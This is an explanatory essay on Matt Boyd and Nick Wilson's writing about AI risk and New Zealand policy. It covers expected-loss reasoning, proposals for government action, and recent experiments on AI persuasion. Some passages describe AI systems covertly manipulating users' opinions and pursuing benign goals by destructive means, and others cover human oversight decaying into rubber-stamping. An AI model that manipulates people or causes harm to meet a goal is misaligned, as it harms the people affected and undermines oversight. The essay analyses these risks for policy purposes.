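# Adapt Research on Artificial Intelligence Risk and New Zealand's Response

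## Adapt Research and New Zealand's AI debate before November 2017

Adapt Research is a New Zealand consultancy that works on health, technology and catastrophic risk. Its owner, Matt Boyd, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago in Wellington, have written since 2017 about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and what the New Zealand government should do about them. Their two main papers on the subject appeared in the journal *Policy Quarterly* in November 2017 and February 2020. When they began, the country's AI debate was new and had been shaped by a business white paper, a ministry's digital strategy and a newly formed industry association, all of which favoured faster adoption of AI.

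### The authors and their other work

Boyd completed a PhD in philosophy at Victoria University of Wellington in 2011. His profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his specialisms as philosophy of biology, health sciences, future generations and the ethics of AI. His earlier papers range from a 2008 defence of memes (the idea that pieces of culture copy themselves much as genes do) to a 2016 study of how pharmacy and medical students respond to ethical dilemmas. He is also executive director of Islands for the Future of Humanity, a registered charity. Wilson's current research is on resilience against catastrophes, especially severe pandemics and nuclear war, according to the author note in Boyd and Wilson (2025), *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*. Boyd and Wilson, neither of whom came to AI from computer science, treat it as public health researchers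 treat any hazard to a population, weighing it against other hazards.

AI is a small part of their work. In June 2017, five months before their first AI paper, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2017) asked in *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* how bad a pandemic would have to be to justify closing New Zealand's border completely. Boyd and Wilson later looked for the islands best able to preserve a complex society through a global collapse. Boyd told North & South in an interview for *The Scholar of Doom* (October 2021) that New Zealand, Australia and Iceland ranked highest across 13 variables. A project on national resilience followed after 2020, with nuclear war as a main concern. As part of that work, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* puts the land needed to feed the whole country on wheat and carrots at 116,000 hectares,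 or 19% of current cropping land. The share rises to 48% in the worst nuclear winter the researchers considered.

The summaries of eleven consecutive Adapt Research blog posts from about 2023 mention AI twice, both times in a list with nuclear war, volcanoes and biological threats. In their 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson worked from a list of 14 stresses on the global system, including the spread of AI. The business news outlet BusinessDesk introduced Boyd as one of New Zealand's few researchers on threats to the future of humanity.

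Boyd and Wilson (2021) declared in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that they had funded the research themselves. Philanthropic donors paid for the resilience project, according to Boyd, Wilson and colleagues in *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, a response to a consultation on critical infrastructure. The payment most relevant to AI came in 2019, when the AI Forum of New Zealand, an association of companies, researchers and public bodies that promotes AI, paid Boyd for research and writing. Boyd and Wilson (2020) disclosed this payment in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. It came after the first AI paper, so it cannot have influenced that paper.

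### Four terms

Most AI in use in 2016 was narrow. A chess program, for example, could not drive a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks, so the same system could draft a contract and diagnose a tumour. Definitions vary. *Determining our future*, an October 2016 white paper by the Institute of Directors and Chapman Tripp, required success at any intellectual task a human can perform. Boyd and Wilson (2017), in *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, used a less demanding standard, writing of systems more capable than humans at most tasks.

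Large language models, such as those ChatGPT runs on, are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. They do not appear in the 2016 white paper or the 2017 article, and became central to the argument only later.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of crippling damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. In 2021 Boyd and Wilson set the threshold at the loss of 10% or more of the human population, trillions of dollars of damage, or both. The financial threshold is far easier to meet. Covid-19 caused 27 million excess deaths and many trillions of dollars of harm, according to figures Boyd and Wilson gave in 2025. It therefore qualifies on financial damage, but the deaths amount to only about a third of one per cent of humanity.

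An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of a flourishing civilisation. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is a clear example. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild.

### Probability times harm

Boyd and Wilson compare such dangers by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a NZ$1 million house is an expected loss of NZ$1,000, so by this reasoning the owner should pay up to that amount to remove the danger. A very unlikely event can therefore deserve more spending than a common one if it would do enough harm.

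Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, applied the method to the whole country. They assumed a stable population of six million from 2040 and looked 1,000 years ahead. Their unit was the life-year, one year lived by one person. They discounted at 1% a year, so that a life-year counts for less the further off it lies, and this shrinks a total of nearly six billion life-years to 585 million. Of these, 70 million belong to people already alive and 515 million to people not yet born. They priced a life-year at NZ$45,000, roughly New Zealand's economic output per head, and supposed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming year:

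0.001 × 585 million life-years × NZ$45,000 ≈ NZ$26 billion

They concluded that, on those assumptions, New Zealand could rationally spend up to NZ$26 billion to eliminate the risk, though cooperation with other countries would greatly reduce the cost.

The result depends far more on the assumed probability of an existential catastrophe than on whether future people count. If only people alive now count, the calculation still gives about NZ$3.2 billion. Including future people at a 3% discount rate gives about NZ$8.4 billion. Boyd and Wilson chose a probability of 0.1% as a simple exercise, and it covers all existential threats together, not AI in particular. They thought it might be too low, because some estimates put the risk at 25% or more over the century, or about 0.3% a year. A probability of one in a million would give NZ$26 million. New Zealand also cannot eliminate a global risk alone,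 and by this calculation a programme that removed a hundredth of it would be worth NZ$260 million. Counting lives outside New Zealand, which the calculation leaves out, would raise the figure.

The border closure study has stronger evidence behind it. Boyd and colleagues modelled a pandemic like that of 1918 but with half the death rate, which would kill 12,400 New Zealanders. Assuming that tourists would return gradually once the border reopened, they found that a 26-week closure that kept the disease out would leave the country NZ$9.3 billion better off. A closure that failed, and only reduced cases and deaths by 10%, would leave it NZ$3.7 billion worse off. Closing the border is therefore worthwhile on average if it has more than about a 28% chance of working. The team could draw its infection and death rates from the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009. Nobody has such records for an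 AI catastrophe, so any probability for one has to come from expert opinion or argument.

The same gap weakens Boyd and colleagues' best statistic. In the infrastructure submission, they argued that a few extreme events cause almost all the harm from disasters, and pointed out that Covid-19 accounts for 95% of disaster deaths so far this century. That is a good reason to prepare for extreme events, especially pandemics, but it doesn't show whether AI is among the extreme risks.

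In the 2018 article, Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that many of these probabilities may never be measurable with any accuracy, in which case general resilience might be a better investment than preventing one specific disaster. They also argued that governments should not set priorities by expected loss alone, because they must consider how far they can reduce a risk and at what cost. The method involves a moral choice as well. Boyd told North & South that his approach is utilitarian, meaning that it seeks the most benefit for the most people, including future generations. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences would not decide priorities by such a calculation alone.

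### The debate in 2016 and 2017

The Institute of Directors, a professional association for company directors, and the law firm Chapman Tripp wrote the white paper of October 2016, which made a hopeful case for AI. They argued that AI could give large numbers of pupils personalised teaching and monitor elderly people's health cheaply, and that it would soon find malignant tumours in scans more accurately than expert radiologists. Poorer communities might gain from services that predicted their needs. Some uses were already under way or planned in New Zealand. Ports of Auckland was partly automating its container terminal, a district health board in Auckland had agreed to test IBM's Watson system, and Domino's Pizza was about to launch a drone delivery service. The two bodies left open whether AI would reduce employment overall, since it might follow earlier industrial revolutions and eventually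 create more work than it destroyed.

The two bodies thought New Zealand had a particular reason to care about AI. It is a developed country that depends on productivity gains for growth, yet it concentrates on primary production and has invested relatively little in technology companies. They warned that if New Zealand delayed, other countries would realise the gains sooner and it would have to accept technical, ethical and legal standards from overseas. Citing promising examples and the danger of falling behind, they urged many sectors to invest more in AI. They gave no estimate of the return on this investment and conceded that nobody could quantify AI's effect on the economy in advance.

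They expected low-skilled and repetitive jobs to be most at risk and poorer communities to be affected most. They worried about biased profiling in airport security screening, cyber-attacks on infrastructure that relies on AI, and victims being unable to get compensation when a system acts in ways its designers could not foresee. A concern specific to New Zealand was that ACC, the public no-fault scheme that compensates accident victims, could end up subsidising the makers of harmful AI unless care was taken.

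Only one page dealt with loss of control. It included warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and one from Stanford University's long-running study of AI about superintelligent systems that do not act as humans wish. An endnote added that a later panel of the same study thought near-term systems were unlikely to choose by themselves to harm people. Elsewhere the two bodies cited a survey of experts whose median answer gave AI a 50% chance of surpassing general human intelligence within 24 years, and a 90% chance within 60. These views are compatible, because the panel was judging near-term systems and the experts were looking decades ahead. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists in these years arose in the same way, because the optimists were thinking of products that companies were already selling or testing, while the pessimists were thinking of a machine that nobody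 had built.

What the two bodies wanted from the government was a high-level working group. It would bring together expertise in science, business, law, ethics, society and government, consider how AI might affect New Zealand, identify the main opportunities and concerns, and recommend how the country should prepare. Because the technology was moving quickly, the group would reconvene and report periodically. Parts of the public and private sectors were already looking at AI, but no approach covered the whole of government. For comparison the two bodies listed six countries that were further along:

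- The United States had a White House subcommittee to monitor advances in AI.
- A parliamentary committee in the United Kingdom was holding an inquiry.
- Canada's technology council had called for national strategies to keep pace with economic change.
- Japan had proposed international rules that would keep AI networks secure, transparent and under human control.
- Singapore was reorganising its agencies around a "smart nation" programme.
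- South Korea planned a task force on the application and industrialisation of AI.

South Korea sought to develop an AI industry and Japan sought rules for AI. A country could keep up in one of these areas while neglecting the other.

The government's stance leaned towards industry. Boyd and Wilson reported that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), in its 2017 strategy *Building a Digital Nation*, wanted to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI technologies" and promote New Zealand as a test bed for emerging technology. The ministry favoured collaboration between government, industry and Callaghan Innovation, the state's innovation agency. It also supported the new AI Forum, which was to do research to identify opportunities and mitigate risks.

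According to Boyd and Wilson, the forum wanted an open discussion of policy, the economy and skills, and planned to balance the conversation by offering "evidenced arguments against AI doomsayers". Its first research project was a stocktake of AI's likely effects on the economy, society, education and government, including how ready the country was. It was reasonable to test alarming forecasts against evidence, and in 2017 the most alarming ones had little behind them beyond argument and expert opinion. But it was awkward for the ministry to seek help with AI's risks from a body that promoted the technology and had already announced which side of the argument needed correcting.

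Academics were also taking up the subject. The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust, was funding a $400,000 University of Otago project on AI's possible implications for law and public policy, run by the law faculty with the philosophy and computer science departments. In a 2017 Royal Society of New Zealand lecture series, Alistair Knott discussed employment, machine bias, transparency and accountability, and argued for bodies that would bring together AI researchers, companies, economists, lawyers, social scientists and ethicists. His proposal was similar to the working group that the directors and lawyers had requested in their white paper. In November 2017, thirteen months after that paper, Boyd and Wilson endorsed the request and judged that New Zealand still lacked a governmental response compared with some other nations.

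## The 2017 article: four risks and five actions for government

In *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Boyd and Wilson argued that New Zealand's official documents on AI named few risks, and that the lack of detail gave "a false sense of security". Ministries had written about AI mainly as a way to raise economic output, and readers of their reports could easily conclude that it posed few dangers.

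The charge was based on a handful of documents, and Boyd and Wilson had no evidence of how officials or the public had read them. It also applies better to the ministries than to the 2016 white paper, which had already covered biased profiling, job losses and, briefly, loss of control. Boyd and Wilson mainly added detail, because "broad and non-specific risk statements are easy to ignore".

Boyd and Wilson thought some other governments were further ahead. The United States had issued 23 recommendations, and its proposals included ethics training for AI practitioners and monitoring of milestones in AI development. The European Union had new data rules, which Boyd and Wilson understood to give people, in effect, a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Canada's $125 million strategy is a weaker example, because it aimed to make the country a leader in AI and attract talent.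 Boyd and Wilson found no government that had fully dealt with the social changes they feared, let alone existential risk.

### Bias and injustice

An AI system that learns from human data can pick up the prejudices in that data. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, for example, learned to be racist. Boyd and Wilson's New Zealand example was the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a government database that links records about people. The government used it to help target social spending by predicting from past data how different groups were likely to fare.

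The chatbot copied prejudice, whereas a prediction from the linked database can be accurate about a group and still unfair to someone in it. Suppose that 30% of children with a certain family history later need support. An agency that treats every such child as a future client will be wrong about 70% of them. Peter Gluckman, the government's chief science adviser, had warned of this danger in applying group characteristics to an individual. Boyd and Wilson showed how the database could harm people but cited no case in which it had.

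Boyd and Wilson also doubted that human oversight would last. A British government report had noted general agreement that a person should stay "in the loop", but they asked what would happen once the machine was demonstrably more reliable than the person. An official who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong will look reckless, so the safest course is to agree with it. Human oversight could then remain formally in place but have very little effect.

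### AI and public opinion

Advertisers and propagandists already exploit people's mental shortcuts. Boyd and Wilson expected AI to do this far more effectively, by finding patterns in vast stores of personal data and tailoring the message to each recipient. They cited an estimate from the security company Trend Micro that $200,000 would buy enough fake news and social media activity to cause a real protest about an invented issue. They argued that AI could do the same more efficiently, and that people might never realise they were being manipulated. They conceded that attempts to control opinion might fail, with unpredictable results.

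That was mostly conjecture in 2017, but there is now experimental evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

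| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a conversation contained, the more people changed their views, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised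 the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

The participants had also agreed to sit through a conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with someone trying to change their mind. Boyd and Wilson feared influence that people do not notice, and for that the better evidence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

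- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

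Boyd and Wilson were therefore right that AI would become a powerful persuader, but the covert influence they feared most looks weak so far. Individual targeting may also matter less than they thought. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that AI messages tailored to the recipient persuade much better than one generic message. However, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied only one policy, and someone who seldom mentions economics to a chatbot would have seen few of its arguments. None of these teams reproduced the flood of fake accounts and news that Trend Micro described.

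There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that American campaigns were trying out AI text messages in October 2026, sometimes to persuade voters. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, saw no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies was having an effect in the real world.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Boyd and Wilson mostly did not distinguish the two. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because people who cannot spot false claims will struggle to inspect the reasons they are given, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

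### Economic chaos and the loss of meaningful work

The economic argument is that machines replace workers while the profits go to the people who own or understand the machines, which widens inequality. Boyd and Wilson linked this to health, which tends to be worse among people who are worse off. They thought New Zealand might be badly placed to benefit from any new jobs, because a 2017 OECD report had pointed to its low productivity and weakness in mathematics. One possible remedy was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by a tax on robots.

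Boyd and Wilson also raised a much stranger possibility, that if AI systems became better than humans at designing AI systems, economic growth might accelerate until supply outstripped demand and money lost its value. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because a basic income paid out of taxes is little use once money is worth nothing, and owning the machines would no longer make anyone rich in the ordinary sense. A basic income makes more sense during a period of transition, but they did not estimate when that period might begin, how long it might last or how many New Zealand jobs were at stake. They admitted that nobody really knew where it would end.

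The 2017 article's concern about meaning does not depend on unemployment. It draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's "tragedy of the master", in which a master who leaves all the work to servants loses the skill to do it and comes to depend on them. People who hand their work and decisions to AI could likewise remain formally in charge without knowing how anything is done. A basic income would replace lost wages but would do nothing about this.

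### Security and existential risk

Boyd and Wilson began their discussion of the fourth risk with conventional security threats from a 2017 report by the American intelligence agencies: cyber-attacks on AI systems and autonomous weapons in foreign hands. Designers might make such weapons very hard to switch off so that an enemy could not disable them, but then the owners might not be able to stop them either.

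They then described three ways in which AI could threaten humanity's existence:

- **Destructive instructions.** Someone programs a system to do something devastating.
- **Harmful means to good ends.** A system pursues a benevolent goal by a destructive method. A system told to end a disease in cattle, to take a simple case, could succeed by killing every herd.
- **Accidents.** A system fires nuclear weapons without grasping the consequences, or designs a pathogen without knowing that it will infect humans.

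None of this requires a robot. An AI system with an internet connection might interfere with power grids, food supply chains or quarantine systems.

Boyd and Wilson wrote that in the first two cases the AI would be pursuing goals misaligned with those of humans, which blurs an important difference between them. A system that follows destructive instructions is doing what its operator wants, so the defence is to keep such systems away from people who would misuse them. A system that uses harmful means needs a better-specified goal. The defence against accidents is testing and limits on what a system can control. The five actions they proposed include research into ethical, social and psychological questions, but no funding for technical work on making AI systems safe.

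They also said they would avoid the "theological speculation" found in many radical assessments of AI, citing the philosophers David Chalmers and Vincent Müller as examples, and concentrate on social and personal risks. Yet their epigraph is a question from the Chalmers paper they cited, about how to get a good outcome from an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. They also described some of AI's risks as genuinely existential, again citing Chalmers.

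Part of this is defensible. People can worry that an automated weapon might misread a signal, or that a flawed program might cut off a city's electricity, without holding any view about superintelligence. But humanity would survive most catastrophes of this kind. An argument that AI could cause extinction or permanent collapse normally needs either a very capable AI system that people cannot stop, or an accident on the scale of a nuclear war or a lethal pandemic. Chalmers and others were speculating about the first of these. Boyd and Wilson could have dropped the word "existential" or defended the speculation, but they did neither. They gave existential risk two paragraphs and did not estimate its probability.

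### The forecast of general AI

Boyd and Wilson wrote that systems more capable than humans at most tasks were "more probable than not within 20–30 years", citing Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, of whom 170 replied. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the field's most cited authors. Those dates are 23 and 33 years after 2017, so Boyd and Wilson's figure is a fair rounding, if slightly early.

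Müller and Bostrom's survey result is quite uncertain. Some answers lay so far in the future that the mean year was 2081, and 28 respondents said there would never be a 90% chance. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI or its risks, a group unlikely to think the goal impossible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents for their views, but only three replied. Müller and Bostrom stressed that they were gauging opinion, not making well-founded predictions. They also noted that forecasts about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and Boyd and Wilson's 20 to 30 years fits that pattern.

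Forecasts also differ in which milestone they date, and a date for one is little guide to the others. Matching a typical worker in most professions is a lower bar than surpassing humans at most tasks, the standard Boyd and Wilson used. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which came out six months before their article, reports 352 researchers' answers about a still higher bar, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

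Müller and Bostrom had also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18% probability to an existential catastrophe and a further 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance. The most cited authors put catastrophe at 8%, and the AGI conference group at 24%. These estimates are opinions with the weaknesses just described, but even the lowest would have been a stronger argument for government attention than the date Boyd and Wilson quoted.

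### Five actions

Boyd and Wilson proposed that New Zealand policymakers do five things:

1. **Research the risks.** The government should fund studies of AI's ethical, social and psychological effects, and make sure that findings such as those of the University of Otago's law project reach policymakers.
2. **Inform and engage the public.** Officials should follow the work of AI laboratories and research institutes and translate it for the public. Schools might teach digital ethics.
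3. **Produce clear recommendations.** Officials should review existing policy, borrow from abroad where appropriate, and write new policy on bias, media manipulation, autonomy, economic disruption and security.
4. **Take a global lead.** New Zealand should support a single international body on AI and argue for safety, rights and fairness, so that it would not have to follow other countries.
5. **Maintain a vision for the country.** New Zealand should remain a society of equality and autonomy, where people have a right to truthful information and protection from weapons of mass destruction.

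The only source of money Boyd and Wilson named was the government's $410 million Strategic Science Investment Fund, and they did not suggest how much of it should go to AI. They did not rank the four risks or the five actions, set a deadline, or name an agency to take charge. Their vision for the country is a statement of values and includes nothing an official could carry out. They had criticised government reports for vagueness about risks, and the same criticism could fairly be made of their remedies. They said that the article was not the place for normative conclusions and that New Zealanders should decide many of these questions together. That is a good reason to leave open whether to ban individually targeted persuasion, but it does not explain why they did not name a department to organise the discussion.

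### A climate panel or a climate club

The proposal for a global body rests on an analogy with climate change. Greenhouse gases cross borders, so a country bears only part of the harm from its own emissions and can benefit from other countries' cuts without making any itself. Boyd and Wilson thought AI posed a similar problem of collective choice. A country that regulates AI carefully is still exposed to systems built elsewhere, and others may gain an economic advantage by skipping the precautions.

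Boyd and Wilson offered two models. The first is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research and tells governments what scientists know but cannot make any country act. The second is a club that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, whose members would cut their emissions and put tariffs on imports from countries outside, making it cheaper to join than to stay out. Boyd and Wilson presented the panel and the club as alternatives, although the two solve different problems. A panel helps when governments disagree about the facts, while a club helps when they agree but each would rather leave the effort to others.

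The panel transfers to AI fairly easily, since researchers can review evidence on any subject. The club is harder to copy. Its members can measure emissions in tonnes, but AI safety has no such unit. Penalties are also awkward when most of the leading developers are in a few large countries, because a small country that taxed or blocked their products would mainly deprive itself. Finally, a climate club that covered most of the world's emissions would achieve most of the possible benefit, whereas a single developer outside an AI club might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

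Boyd and Wilson pointed to New Zealand's record on women's suffrage and nuclear policy, and thought it could act as an honest broker between larger powers. They did not expect it to coerce other countries. The role of broker suits a panel much better than a club, which needs members that trade enough for exclusion to harm the countries left out.

### A later article in the same journal

Six years later, *An Artificial Intelligence Agenda for New Zealand* (Mulopulos, 2023) took up the proposals in *Policy Quarterly*. Sam Mulopulos, an American on a policy fellowship, had been the lead staff member for the US Senate's cross-party AI caucus. He repeated four of the five actions, leaving out the vision for the country, and found action in some areas, but specific recommendations still appeared "scant".

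Two of Mulopulos's three examples of progress predate the article, so they were not responses to it. The white paper came out in 2016, and the Law Foundation was already funding the Otago project when Boyd and Wilson wrote. The third example was the AI Forum's work to inform, educate and research. On this evidence, the government itself had done little about the proposals by 2023, and Mulopulos's complaint about recommendations was stronger than he made it sound.

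Mulopulos described six American policies that New Zealand could adapt. One was a voluntary framework for managing the risks of an organisation's AI systems. Another was a temporary commission on AI and national security, which worked from 2018 to 2021 and wrote proposals so detailed that Congress could quickly turn many of them into law. Mulopulos suggested that New Zealand set up short-lived expert groups every few years, similar to the white paper's working group. He also acknowledged that American practice was uneven. The White House budget office had still not issued the guidance on government use of AI that the law required.

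In their 2017 article, Boyd and Wilson urged New Zealand to take a global lead. Mulopulos did not dispute the article, but he thought a small country could gain by moving later and copying only what had worked elsewhere. That is sensible advice for rules on government purchasing or biased algorithms, where a country can correct its mistakes, but it offers little protection against an irreversible catastrophe. Mulopulos did not discuss existential risk or the proposed global body.

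## 2018 to 2020: from social harms to global catastrophe

Boyd and Wilson gave existential risk two paragraphs in their 2017 article. In 2018 Boyd wrote a reply to an AI Forum report, and he and Wilson wrote a paper on the value of future lives. By February 2020 large-scale catastrophe was their main subject, and they wanted a permanent government unit to study it.

### The AI Forum's report and Boyd's reply

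The AI Forum of New Zealand published the stocktake it had announced in 2017 as *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018). Its main supporters included MBIE, the bank ANZ, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The forum estimated that AI could add up to NZ$54 billion to GDP by 2035 by taking over repetitive tasks and freeing workers for more valuable ones. It also asserted that AI would not lead to mass unemployment, because the full effect on employment would take 20 to 40 years and the jobs displaced over 40 years would equal only 10% of those the economy creates and destroys anyway. The forum set general AI aside as theoretical. It recommended a national AI strategy and a working group on ethics and society.

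Boyd replied within about a week in *A response to the AI Forum NZ's 'Shaping a Future New Zealand' report* (2018). He praised the report as excellent, readable horizon scanning and agreed that the matter was urgent. He was glad the forum had raised autonomous weapons, on which New Zealand still had no clear position. He thought the ethics working group was essential, provided it was permanent.

Boyd's main objection was that the jobs forecast was too confident. He did not predict mass unemployment, but he doubted that anyone could rule it out by modelling 20 years of a technology that might grow exponentially. He compared such growth to bacteria that double every minute and fill a jar in an hour. An observer who starts to notice them when the jar is a quarter full has only two minutes left before it is full, and two minutes later the bacteria need three more jars. He wanted New Zealand to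 prepare for mass unemployment whether or not it was likely, as a householder insures against fire.

Boyd went too far in suggesting that the safer conclusion was one "reached without analysis". A government with a limited budget needs some idea of the odds to decide how much insurance to buy. But he was right that the forum's conclusion was fragile, because it depended on slow adoption. If the same jobs disappeared in ten years instead of 40, the losses would equal 40% of normal turnover, and it would be much harder to believe the forum's assurance that existing support for workers could cope.

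He also found large gaps. The forum had written very little about manipulation, although the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters, was in the news. It suggested AI as a remedy for problem gambling, but Boyd pointed out that AI could equally find problem gamblers online and lure them back. He proposed that AI systems might have to declare that they are AI and perhaps disclose their goals, such as selling a product or winning a vote. The forum had not discussed a global body either. Boyd also thought it should have put its chapter on society before its chapter on the economy, because society decides which economic benefits it is willing to give up.

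Boyd's most original proposal was a committee, probably independent of the technology industry, to monitor AI and act as an "AI fire alarm". He took the idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who see smoke in a crowded building often wait for someone else to move, and an alarm lets them leave without looking silly. The committee would watch for milestones in AI development and dangerous applications, and might issue colour-coded warnings. An alarm needs a threshold set in advance, but Boyd did not say what the committee should measure or what reading should trigger a warning.

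### What future lives are worth

In August 2018 Boyd and Wilson listed "superintelligent artificial intelligence run amok" among the existential risks, alongside nuclear war and runaway climate change. Nine months earlier they had declined to speculate about superintelligence. Now they were asking whether a country should count people not yet born when deciding how much to spend on avoiding such disasters.

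Boyd and Wilson gave arguments on both sides. A policy that will predictably kill people in 300 years seems wrong, even though nobody can say who the victims will be. On the other hand, most people accept that someone may spend $100,000 on an operation for her sister when the same money could save 1,000 starving children, and obligations might weaken over time as they do with distance. But if they weaken towards the future, they should presumably weaken towards the past too, so a country would owe less for old wrongs such as slavery, conquest and broken treaties. That conclusion is uncomfortable in New Zealand, which still settles claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. Boyd and Wilson also cited the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what people do now would lose its point if humanity were about to end, so even someone who cares only about the living has a reason to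 protect later generations.

Their headline figure of NZ$26 billion, for eliminating a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe in the coming year, looked 1,000 years ahead. It might therefore seem to depend on the very distant future, but a shorter calculation shows otherwise. Over 100 years, at the same 1% discount rate, Boyd and Wilson counted 363 million New Zealand life-years:

0.001 × 363 million life-years × NZ$45,000 ≈ NZ$16 billion

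The other 900 years add only about NZ$10 billion. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life-year a century away counts for 37% of one today, and one a millennium away counts for almost nothing. People not yet born still matter a great deal to the result, because they account for 81% of the life-years even in the first century.

Values also affect which risk should take priority. Boyd and Wilson argued that a public that mainly valued people already alive, and discounted the future, should focus on the risk most likely to occur within about ten years, and they suggested nuclear war. They expected the risk from superintelligent AI to rise later, so the case for prioritising it in 2018 was stronger for someone who cared about future generations.

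They proposed interviews, surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori assemblies) to find out what New Zealanders thought, so that officials and philosophers would not settle this alone. They insisted that the work include Māori views. These methods could show how much people care about their descendants, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### Boyd's work for the AI Forum

Boyd had previously reviewed the AI Forum of New Zealand's work, and the forum's 2019 report, *Towards Our Intelligent Future*, lists him as a contributor. In a February 2020 article, Boyd and Wilson called the report the most comprehensive on AI in New Zealand to date. They disclosed that the forum had paid Boyd, but mentioned only "AI Forum publications", without identifying this report as one he had worked on.

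There is little sign that the money softened their views. They wrote that governments could not rely on developers' ethics policies and needed to legislate. The forum now touched on manipulation of citizens, cyber-attack and totalitarian practices, topics closer to Boyd's concerns than most of its 2018 report.

### Six risks without an adequate response

Boyd and Wilson began the 2020 article by acknowledging progress on the social harms they had described in 2017. Statistics New Zealand had reviewed the government's algorithms and drafted a charter for their use. The Productivity Commission was studying automation and jobs. New Zealand had started the Christchurch Call, an international effort to stop extremist content online. Boyd and Wilson then turned to six larger risks that they thought policymakers had not adequately addressed.

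Boyd and Wilson argued that forged text and video, spread by recommendation algorithms, could erode democracy. They accepted that changing people's minds is difficult, but false material can still confuse a debate until voters no longer share any facts, and elections then produce erratic results that do not represent them. This is a better argument than the one they made in 2017 because it doesn't require anyone to be persuaded, so the 2026 experiment in which eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely moved opinion does not refute it. Their evidence was thin, though. They cited a modelling study in which recommendation algorithms kept a population from converging on agreed beliefs, but this does not show that elections would fail.

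Totalitarianism could arrive gradually. Facial recognition, data-harvesting apps and software that detects emotions would each remove a little privacy. People who know they are being watched keep unpopular opinions to themselves, which makes it harder for activists to organise and for employees to expose wrongdoing. Automated systems can also record and punish an offence instantly. Boyd and Wilson cited political scientist Allan Dafoe's warning that robots would lack human soldiers' reluctance to fire on protesters. A government with these tools would be hard to remove, so a temporary loss of freedom could become permanent.

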